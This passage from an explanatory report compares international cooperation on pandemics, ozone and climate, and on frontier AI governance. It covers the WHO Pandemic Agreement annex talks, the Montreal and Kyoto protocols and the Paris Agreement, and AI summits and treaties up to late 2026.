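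The WHO's right to use unofficial sources is therefore one of the more useful parts of the regulations, because it makes concealed outbreaks more likely to be exposed. The regulations do less about travel bans. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa and Botswana quickly reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron. Dozens of countries stopped flights from southern Africa within days, although the variant had already reached Europe. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in genetic sequencing.

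South Africa did report, so its example shows that openness can hurt a country, but that this risk does not always stop governments from reporting. Travel limits may also protect the countries that impose them. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders in 2020 and had very few deaths that year. Under a rule against bans, governments would give up something that may save their own citizens, in the hope that other countries will report sooner next time.

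### Indonesia's influenza samples

The regulations require governments to share information about an outbreak but do not clearly require them to share samples of the virus. Laboratories had long sent influenza viruses to a network run by the WHO, which passed them free to companies making vaccines. Around the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine. Indonesia soon had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, but it did not expect to be able to afford the vaccine or get it in time. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that a country has sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory.

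Critics said Indonesia was endangering everyone, including Indonesians, by making it harder to spot a dangerous change in the virus. But Indonesia's complaint proved reasonable. When a different influenza virus caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine.

In 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It introduced access and benefit sharing for influenza, in which countries supply pathogen samples and genetic data and receive a share of the vaccines, tests and drugs made from them. Countries send viruses to the WHO's laboratory network. A vaccine company that wants the viruses signs a contract with the WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating 10% of its pandemic vaccine or selling 10% at affordable prices. Companies also pay a total of about $28 million a year, which helps fund the laboratories,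 according to the Pan American Health Organization.

The WHO has used these contracts to secure roughly 10% of future pandemic influenza vaccine. Indonesia got better terms by withholding virus samples that companies and other governments needed. But the framework covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and no influenza pandemic has yet tested it. It also deals mainly with physical samples, while companies can now often start work from a genetic sequence found online.

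### What COVID-19 showed

On 31 December 2019 WHO staff noticed a statement by health officials in Wuhan, China, about a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO asked China for details the next day and got a reply on 3 January. A team in Shanghai published the virus's genome on 11 January without official permission, and the authorities closed the team's laboratory for "rectification" the following day. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus spread between people. Fear of travel bans may have contributed to these delays, but local officials also wanted calm during their annual political meetings, and it is unclear which motive mattered more.

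The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. An independent panel that reviewed the response called February a lost month, because most governments waited to see what would happen. Faster reporting would have helped only governments that were ready to act on it.

Vaccines arrived in less than a year, and governments competed for them. Wealthy countries bought up the first doses, so developing countries could not vaccinate even their health workers at first, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. India, whose largest vaccine maker was supposed to supply much of the developing world, also kept doses for itself, halting most exports in the spring of 2021 during a terrible epidemic at home. By the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

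Smallpox vaccine was cheap and plentiful, and giving it to a poor country helped eradicate the disease. In early 2021, each dose of COVID-19 vaccine sent abroad was one that a voter at home could have had. The vaccines were also much better at preventing deaths than at stopping the virus from spreading, so vaccinating foreigners protected the donor's own people less than campaigners claimed. The moral case for sharing remained strong, but donors had less to gain from it than they had with smallpox.

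### The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025

The WHO's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a new pandemic agreement and reached one after three years of talks. When Slovakia unexpectedly demanded a vote in May 2025, members approved the text 124 to 0, with 11 abstentions, and the full assembly adopted it by consensus the next day (Greenup and Morich, *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted*, 2025). The United States had stopped attending, and some observers thought its absence made the other countries more constructive.

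The text (WHO, 2025) requires members to make plans to prevent outbreaks, strengthen health services, support research and help poorer countries make vaccines. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "subject to the availability of resources" qualify most of these duties. A member "shall consider" setting aside some of its purchased vaccines for countries in need, and "should avoid" stockpiling more than it is likely to use. The hardest dispute, over whether companies must share their manufacturing know-how, lasted until April 2025. Negotiators settled it by adding the phrase "as mutually agreed" to each mention of transferring know-how and defining the phrase in a footnote.

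The agreement gives the WHO little power over governments. Even Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), which criticises the agreement, cites the clause under which nothing in the text lets the organisation impose vaccination mandates or lockdowns. The agreement also does not compensate a country for trade it loses by reporting an outbreak.

Article 12 sets out a more demanding exchange. Countries would quickly share pathogens with pandemic potential and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, drugs and tests as it produced them. It would donate at least 10% of its production, and the WHO could buy the rest of its share at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

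Manufacturers produced roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2021. Twenty percent of that would have been 2.2 billion, more than twice what Covax, the main international sharing scheme, had delivered by then. But the 20% applies only to manufacturers that take part, so if they made half of the world's supply, the WHO would receive 10% of it.

Article 12 leaves the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. The annex must specify the pathogens covered, the companies taking part and the terms of their contracts. The agreement cannot open for signature until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. This order protects developing countries' bargaining power, because without it they could be bound to watch for outbreaks under a treaty that never delivered the vaccines.

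### Who wants what from the annex

Developing countries generally want companies to accept firm obligations before countries promise to share pathogens. At the assembly in May 2026, Namibia objected that the text might use "shall" for access obligations but "options" for benefit-sharing, and Nigeria wanted to require manufacturers to transfer technology. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that developing countries were still united on binding contracts in September.

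The European Union, home to many large drug companies, wants rules that encourage research and attract companies. Other rich countries share much of its position, though neither camp is uniform:

| Question | Many developing countries | Many producer states |
|---|---|---|
| What should the annex say about contracts? | Include complete standard contracts | Set minimum terms and let the WHO negotiate each contract |
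| When should benefits begin? | During early outbreaks and emergencies too | Mainly in a declared pandemic |
| Which pathogens should it cover? | A clearly limited group | A group that can be extended more easily |
| When must a country notify the WHO? | After it has assessed the risk | Within 24 hours of identifying the pathogen |

In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, Ramakrishnan (2026) describes the last three disputes. The European Union worries that a country might not disclose a dangerous pathogen because it posed no immediate risk. Other countries reply that scientists may find such organisms in remote places where they threaten nobody. One delegate said that developing countries could not accept a duty to share while rich countries refused to provide benefits in the early stages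 of an outbreak.

African countries have proposed a "federated model", in which countries or regions would keep pathogen samples and sequences. A manufacturer would have to accept a data access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using them (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The European Union has instead proposed a "hybrid model". According to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), both models include a laboratory network, recognised databases and binding contracts, but they differ on where the data should be held, the terms on which others may use it and when a company's obligations begin.

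This disagreement is hard to resolve because openness has benefits. In January 2020 the American company Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome appeared online. If every user had needed to sign a contract first, the work might have started later. But if anyone can download a sequence anonymously, a company can use it, refuse to sign a contract and sell all its vaccine to the highest bidder. Pakistan, speaking for its region in November, argued that countries will share quickly when they can trace how others use their data and "see what comes back".

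Manufacturers prefer quick access to pathogens with few conditions. Their main international federation, the IFPMA, offered in 2022 to reserve part of production in future pandemics for vulnerable people in poorer countries, provided that rich governments gave political and financial support. It opposes compulsory technology transfer, which it says would discourage investment. Companies have an obvious interest in making that argument, but getting them to participate is a real difficulty. If firms making 90% of the world's vaccine agreed to contribute 10% of their production, the WHO would receive 9% of the supply. If a 20% contribution drove away enough firms to leave only 45% of production in the scheme, the WHO would still receive 9%.

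Governments could solve this by requiring companies in their territory to join. One campaign group has suggested following a recent treaty on the high seas, under which governments enforce benefit sharing and a patent or product sale can trigger the obligation. A company could then no longer avoid sharing benefits by getting the sequence from another source. But producer states would have to impose the cost on their own industries, and many are reluctant.

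### Missed deadlines and the American withdrawal

Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex in time for the assembly of May 2026. By March, positions had become "even more fixed", according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation. On 1 May, WHO (2026) announced that negotiators needed more time. The assembly extended the talks to May 2027 and told negotiators to develop the binding contracts as well. Spain cited the Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks under way at the time as a reason to finish.

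When talks resumed in September, the European negotiator Americo Zampetti warned that polarisation over access to pathogens could derail the agreement (Cullinan, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, 2026). A two-week meeting that ended on 13 November again produced no annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that the chairs saw "significant progress" on both access and benefits, and that members reaffirmed the May 2027 target. Members have scheduled three more rounds, in January, February and March.

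The United States will probably stay outside whatever WHO members agree. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025, citing the organisation's handling of COVID-19 and what he called unfairly large American payments. The American government says the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. It has also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, which created a new category of "pandemic emergency". The WHO has lost its largest contributor, and the United States, home to many of the leading vaccine companies, has no duty under the agreement to make them take part. Since late 2025 the American government has also sought separate deals in which African governments share samples in return for health aid. These deals could let American companies obtain pathogens without signing the WHO's contracts.

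COVID-19 killed almost 15 million people in its first two years, by the WHO's estimate, about 19,000 times as many as SARS. SARS led to binding rules on reporting in little more than two years, but nearly seven years after the first cases of COVID-19, no state has been able to sign the Pandemic Agreement. The comparison is not quite fair, because work on the 2005 revision began before SARS and did not involve sharing scarce vaccines. Still, it shows that the scale of a catastrophe is a poor guide to how much governments will agree to afterwards.

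The pandemic's deaths persuaded governments to negotiate, and 124 of them voted for a text that requires little of most of them. But producer states have not yet agreed to guarantee vaccines to others, and developing countries have not agreed to share pathogens without that guarantee. The pandemic also gave governments reasons to rely on themselves, since those that had bought vaccine early or made their own got it first. An annex in May 2027 would be an achievement, but it would be hardest to honor during the next pandemic, when governments would have to let companies export vaccine that their own citizens were still waiting for.

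## The ozone layer and the climate

In 1987, governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they have since phased out nearly all of them. They have been negotiating about climate change since the early 1990s, but greenhouse gas emissions are still at record levels. Both are aggregate-effort problems, in which the result depends on the combined efforts of all countries, so the type of problem cannot explain why governments have made more progress on ozone.

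### Chlorine in the stratosphere

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin layer of it, mostly 15 to 30 km above the ground, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays from the 1930s, do not break down in the lower atmosphere. As NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains, they circulate for decades until they reach the upper stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way.

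The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs. It was a framework for later protocols, and some people now propose the same two-stage design for AI. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning dramatically each spring. In NASA's record, the lowest reading fell from 194 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone) in 1979 to 124 in 1985.

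When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and some still suspected that weather was the cause. The negotiators were acting on a forecast of ozone loss, which the hole had made much harder to ignore.

### What the United States stood to gain

The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion by 2165, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If only the United States made the cuts, it would still gain $1,373 billion. The President's economic advisers had concluded before the signing that the benefits far exceeded the costs.

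Estimates that run to 2165 are necessarily rough, but even if the agency had overstated the benefits of acting alone tenfold, the true benefits would still have been more than six times the cost. This matches the case above 10% in the race between two states described earlier, where a state does better by holding back whatever its rival does. The United States had a reason to want a treaty, since other countries' cuts would more than double its gain, but its own cuts were worthwhile without one.

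Several circumstances also made industry easier to win over. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. The company expected American regulation anyway, and preferred rules that also bound its foreign competitors. It had the laboratories to develop substitutes, which it could hope to sell at a higher price.

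Britain and France, whose companies exported CFCs, resisted deep cuts for much of the negotiation. China and India, which wanted cheap refrigerators for their growing populations, did not sign the treaty.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

The protocol first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999 and gave poorer countries ten more years. Three other provisions did much to make it universal and strengthen it.

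Members may not trade CFCs with countries outside the protocol, or import products such as refrigerators that contain them. A country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and its customers, and a company could not escape the rules by moving its factory there. Barrett credits these restrictions with much of the protocol's success in deterring free-riding. Members rarely had to use the restrictions because nearly every country joined, so their effect is hard to measure.

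In 1990 governments added the Multilateral Fund to the Montreal Protocol, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund's budget for 2024–2026 was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). An independent estimate put the need for 2027–2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that governments meeting in Kigali in November agreed on $695 million. That would be a 28% cut, though 695 may be a misprint of 965.

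The schedule can also change without a new treaty. If scientists find that the cuts are too slow, members can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the phase-out of any chemical already on the list, and the decision binds everyone. In practice, they have always reached consensus. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state must ratify. This design let governments start with a modest promise and strengthen it as substitutes appeared, whereas Rabitz's theory would predict that the early rules would lock them in.

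### The phase-out and the recovery

The protocol has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press, and every country has ratified it. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the chemicals last so long. The official scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

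The severity of the ozone hole depends partly on the weather, so a single year is weak evidence of a trend. The 2025 hole was one of the least severe in more than two decades, with a maximum loss of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010 (WMO 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that keeps the Antarctic air cold, and adds that the hole would have been even larger without the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. To separate the effect of the chemicals from that of the weather, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, compared the observed changes at different heights and times of year with the pattern that models predict when the chemicals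 decline. The two matched, which is good evidence that the Montreal Protocol is working.

Verification is unusually easy because CFCs escape into air that other countries can sample. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen. The source seemed to be illegal production in north-east China. Governments took up the matter, and by 2021 the chemical was back to its pre-2012 level, according to Le Canadian's *Cooling Paradox Must Be Addressed*. Nobody had to inspect a Chinese factory to detect the violation, so the tradeoff between transparency and security hardly arose. But the monitoring network has large gaps, so a source far from any station could go unnoticed for longer.

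The largest remaining problem is the protocol's exemption for chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators allowed it because they assumed that only 0.5% of these chemicals would leak and that their use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) dispute both assumptions in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), they found that about 3.6% leaks, that use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that at current rates these emissions could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by six to eleven years. Members discussed the chemicals in November 2025 but postponed a decision, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

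Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which commits them to cut HFC use by 80% by 2047. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) cites an estimate that the original protocol will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, because CFCs also trap heat. The ozone treaty may well have done more to limit warming than the Kyoto Protocol, the first climate treaty with binding targets.

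### Kyoto's binding targets

Governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and added the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Kyoto required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels in 2008–2012. Developing countries had no targets, because they had contributed much less to the problem and were poorer.

Because of this division, the treaty lost its most important participant, the United States. Five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without binding developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

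In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) cites an estimate that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it only $12 billion in benefits. The estimate dates from around 2000, and later research would put the harm from warming higher and the cost of clean energy lower. Most of Kyoto's benefits would also have gone to other countries. But an American president who looked only at the national interest had a far weaker case for Kyoto than Ronald Reagan had for Montreal.

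The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005 after Russia ratified it. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. But each country had to agree to its next target, so it could ask for an easier one or refuse one altogether. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, and said that complying would cost C$14 billion. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but took no targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created those targets came into force on the last day of that period.

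Most countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their first targets. Russia and some eastern European countries needed little effort, because the collapse of communist industry had cut their emissions before the protocol was signed. Meanwhile, emissions from China, which had no binding target, grew so fast that they overtook those of the United States in about 2006, and the countries bound by Kyoto produced a shrinking share of the world's total.

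### Paris's national pledges

The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead lets each country decide what it will contribute. It aims to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Governments must submit a new pledge every five years and report on their progress, but the agreement does not oblige them to achieve what they pledged, and the committee that reviews compliance cannot punish anyone. Every five years governments also assess their collective progress, which is supposed to put pressure on them to raise their next pledges.

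Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, including China, India and the United States. President Trump took the United States out in 2020, President Biden brought it back in 2021, and Trump began a second withdrawal in January 2025 that took effect a year later. He has also ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 United Nations climate convention. The State Department said it did not support the United Nations' 2025 emissions report and that environmental agreements must not put "undue burdens" on the United States, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). A Biden-era pledge to cut American emissions by 61% from the 2005 level by 2035 has lapsed.

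The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledges with what the temperature goals require. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) summarises its latest *Emissions Gap Report*, published in October 2026:

| What governments do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C |
| Carry out their pledges in full | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

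UNEP considers it too late to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. On the lowest path it still thinks possible, warming peaks at about 1.7°C to 1.8°C and has an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, while the pledges would cut them by 11% to 15%. Emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, so under the pledges, annual emissions in 2035 would be roughly 18 to 20 billion tonnes higher than on that path.

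The outlook is worse than a year earlier. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* attributes this partly to the American withdrawal and to scientists revising past emissions upwards. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, by far the largest increase of any country.

### The Antalya conference of November 2026

Members of the climate convention meet every year. Their 31st conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Türkiye, on 22 November, two days late, and failed to adopt its main political text, the proposed Antalya Pact. According to Vasilopoulos in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*, this was the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009. The United States was absent for the second year running.

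In 2023 governments agreed to move away from fossil fuels. Russia and 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia opposed repeating this explicitly, and the final COP31 draft did not mention fossil fuels. It acknowledged that warming would exceed 1.5°C and called for a large expansion of carbon capture, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. The European Union, Britain, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others refused to accept the draft, which blocked it because the conference decides by consensus.

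Who was to blame is less clear. Officials of the Turkish presidency said Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and the EU had then objected to trade provisions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The presidency had its own reputation to protect. Campaigners also accused the Europeans of using the dispute to avoid promising more money.

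Governments agreed on 36 agenda items, including rules for carbon markets, but not on how to track their promise to triple aid for adapting to climate change. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia and Russia also objected to the draft decision on cutting emissions, and that countries pledged about $50 million to a fund with a target of at least $1.2 billion by 2029.

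### Whether Paris has changed anything

The Paris Agreement can still be working even when a climate conference fails. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports UNEP's argument that the agreement helped lower projections of warming and encouraged governments to adopt renewable energy, climate policies and targets. In 2015, the world was projected to warm by 3°C to 4°C by 2100 under existing policies, compared with 2.8°C now. The agreement also gave companies and investors a reason to expect stricter rules. A bank that expects governments to restrict coal is less likely to finance a coal plant that must run for forty years, even if no treaty forbids it.

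It is hard to say how much of the decline the Paris Agreement caused. Solar panels had become far cheaper before 2015, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese factories, and their price has kept falling. Governments worried about imported fuel or smog would have bought many of them anyway. Some of the policies also came from governments that already favoured climate action before Paris. The agreement has plausibly changed policy and expectations, but the projections alone cannot establish this, and the latest projections are not improving.

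### Two experiments on averting a catastrophe

Economists and biologists have used laboratory games to study why people who know about a shared danger may still do too little. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, an average of €20 each, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone risked losing all their remaining money. The researchers told different groups that the chance of this was 90%, 50% or 10%, and tested ten groups at each level:

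| Chance of losing everything | Expected payoff if nobody contributes | Payoff if everyone contributes €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Groups cooperated more when the danger was greater, but half of them still failed when the students had five times as much to gain by succeeding. Most of the groups that failed came close. Some members had contributed too little early on, and the others would not or could not make up the difference.

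In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) examined a different kind of uncertainty, about how much a group must contribute to avoid a loss. They put 400 students in groups of ten and let each student contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In some groups, the students knew that each of them would lose €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. In others, they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Before contributing, the students could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

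More than three-quarters of the groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. When the threshold was uncertain, more than three-quarters of groups contributed fewer than 100 chips, which made the loss certain. When only the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, the uncertainty did little harm.

The students' incentives explain the difference. If everyone contributes 15 chips and the threshold is known to be 150, a student who holds back one chip saves at most €1 and loses €15. Anyone who trusts the others to contribute will do the same. If the threshold is uncertain and the group has reached 150, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each student, and each also receives €0.05 from the chip, so a student would spend €1 to gain €0.20, while the ten together would gain €2. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and talking about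 a target did not solve it. The students proposed more than they pledged and pledged more than they gave, much as governments have done under the Paris Agreement.

By the same arithmetic, a student would willingly buy the €1 chip only if the range of possible thresholds were narrower than about 16 chips. Climate scientists cannot predict nearly that precisely when an ice sheet will collapse. The 1.5°C and 2°C limits are political targets, and nobody expects a sudden catastrophe when either is crossed.

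Experiments in which students play for small sums cannot show what states will do. A government answers to voters and industries, has far more or less at stake than its neighbours, and can offer money or threaten trade sanctions. It also spends other people's money, often to protect people who are not yet born. The experiments can show cause and effect, however, because the groups differed only in what the researchers told them. The results make it hard to argue that a vague threat of catastrophe is enough to make states cooperate, since it was not enough even for groups of ten people who had equal wealth, sat in the same room and had an hour available.

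They explain the contrast between ozone and climate less well. The ozone layer had no known threshold either, and governments protected it anyway.

### Why the results differed

Cost is the main reason countries have cooperated more successfully on ozone than on climate. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had, while almost any country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the full cost and receives a small share of the benefit. Bringing in poorer countries also takes far more money for climate than for ozone. The Multilateral Fund for ozone has recently spent about $320 million a year. In 2024 rich countries promised to lead in raising $300 billion a year for climate finance by 2035, more than 900 times as much, and many developing countries called even that inadequate.

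Substitutes helped keep the cost low, but they were partly a result of the treaty. In 1987 industry had no good replacement for CFCs in several important uses. The protocol made companies confident that replacements would have a market, and they found replacements faster than most people had expected. Clean energy has followed a similar course more slowly. It can now replace coal cheaply in many power stations, but it is still difficult to use for steel, cement and long flights.

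Protecting the climate requires many more people within each country to change what they do than protecting the ozone layer did. Replacing CFCs meant changing the products of a few industries, and most customers never noticed. Cutting carbon affects power stations, cars, farms and home heating, and many voters can see the cost. This difference matters more than the number of governments involved, because the G20 members produce about three-quarters of greenhouse gas emissions, so a fairly small group of governments could make most of the cuts.

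Trade restrictions probably helped the Montreal Protocol a great deal, and Kyoto had none. But the restrictions worked partly because compliance was cheap, which made joining much better than being shut out of the market. Customs officers could also recognise a refrigerator that contained CFCs, whereas making almost any product emits some carbon. In 2026 the European Union began charging importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and a few other goods, and its trading partners have objected strongly. A broad penalty on countries outside a climate treaty would be harder to calculate and would invite retaliation.

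Visible harm is the weakest of these explanations. The ozone hole gave the public a simple image, and many of the people expected to get skin cancer lived in the countries that made CFCs. That must have helped in 1987. But the world has now warmed by about 1.4°C, and floods and heatwaves are much easier to see than thinning ozone over Antarctica. The United States still left the Paris Agreement, and in Antalya the remaining members could not even agree to mention fossil fuels.

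With only two cases, nobody can measure how much each difference contributed, especially since most of them made ozone the easier problem. Success also affects the producers differently. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and sell their replacements to the same customers. Saudi Arabia and Russia have no comparable product to replace oil and gas, so an effective climate treaty would deprive them of much of their income, and under a consensus rule they can help to block it.

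## What governments have agreed on AI

Governments began negotiating about the dangers of advanced AI in 2023. They have since issued many declarations, but few are binding. No agreement limits the AI systems that the United States and China, the two leading developers, may build. In September 2026 the two countries promised to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, which is the closest they have come to a joint safety measure.

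### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain invited governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. They discussed frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The United States and China both signed a declaration that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. Three more summits followed:

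| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What they promised | Who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | To study the risks together and meet again | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union | To work on defining which risks from frontier AI are too severe | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | To make AI inclusive and sustainable | United States, Britain |
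| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the United States and China | To spread the benefits of AI through voluntary initiatives | – |

These declarations are not legally binding. The most specific promises came from companies. In Seoul, 16 of them, including the Chinese company Zhipu, promised to decide what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company set its own limits, and no government agreed to enforce them.

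The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address hard questions about national security. Both signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said there that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that governments are moving towards common limits. More of them signed in New Delhi than at Bletchley partly because the summit focused less on catastrophic risks, which divide them, and more on access to AI and its economic benefits, which nearly all of them want.

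### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, wrote the first international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe may join. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified it, and China has not signed.

A country that joins the convention must make sure its public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It must assess the risks of AI systems, give people a way to complain about violations, and consider whether to ban some uses. For private companies, it can either apply the convention's rules directly or deal with the risks by other means. Members report to one another on what they have done, but no inspector or court checks them.

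The convention has large exceptions. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to work that protects their national security. It also exempts most research on systems that are not yet in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. These exceptions cover much of what rival states fear from one another. The European Union's AI Act requires far more of the companies that build frontier AI, but it is the law of one bloc, whose members already share a court and a parliament.

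### The United Nations bodies and the International AI Safety Report

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, both limited to non-military matters. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must summarise the evidence on AI each year without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others discuss that evidence and compare policies.

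The General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States called the panel an overreach by the United Nations. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. The General Assembly had designed the Geneva meeting to end with a summary by its chairs instead of a negotiated text, so the meeting could not create obligations. So far these bodies have given smaller countries a place in the discussion, but they have no power over the countries that build frontier AI.

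The governments at Bletchley had already commissioned a separate review of the evidence, the International AI Safety Report, from a group led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and organisations nominated advisers. The report describes what AI systems can do, how they might cause harm and how well safeguards work, but recommends no policies. It also warns of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose the wrong rules if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof.

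Such a report could bring governments' estimates of the danger closer together, though it cannot remove the temptation to race. But the United States, which had supported the first edition, declined to endorse the second.

### The incidents and the road to Washington

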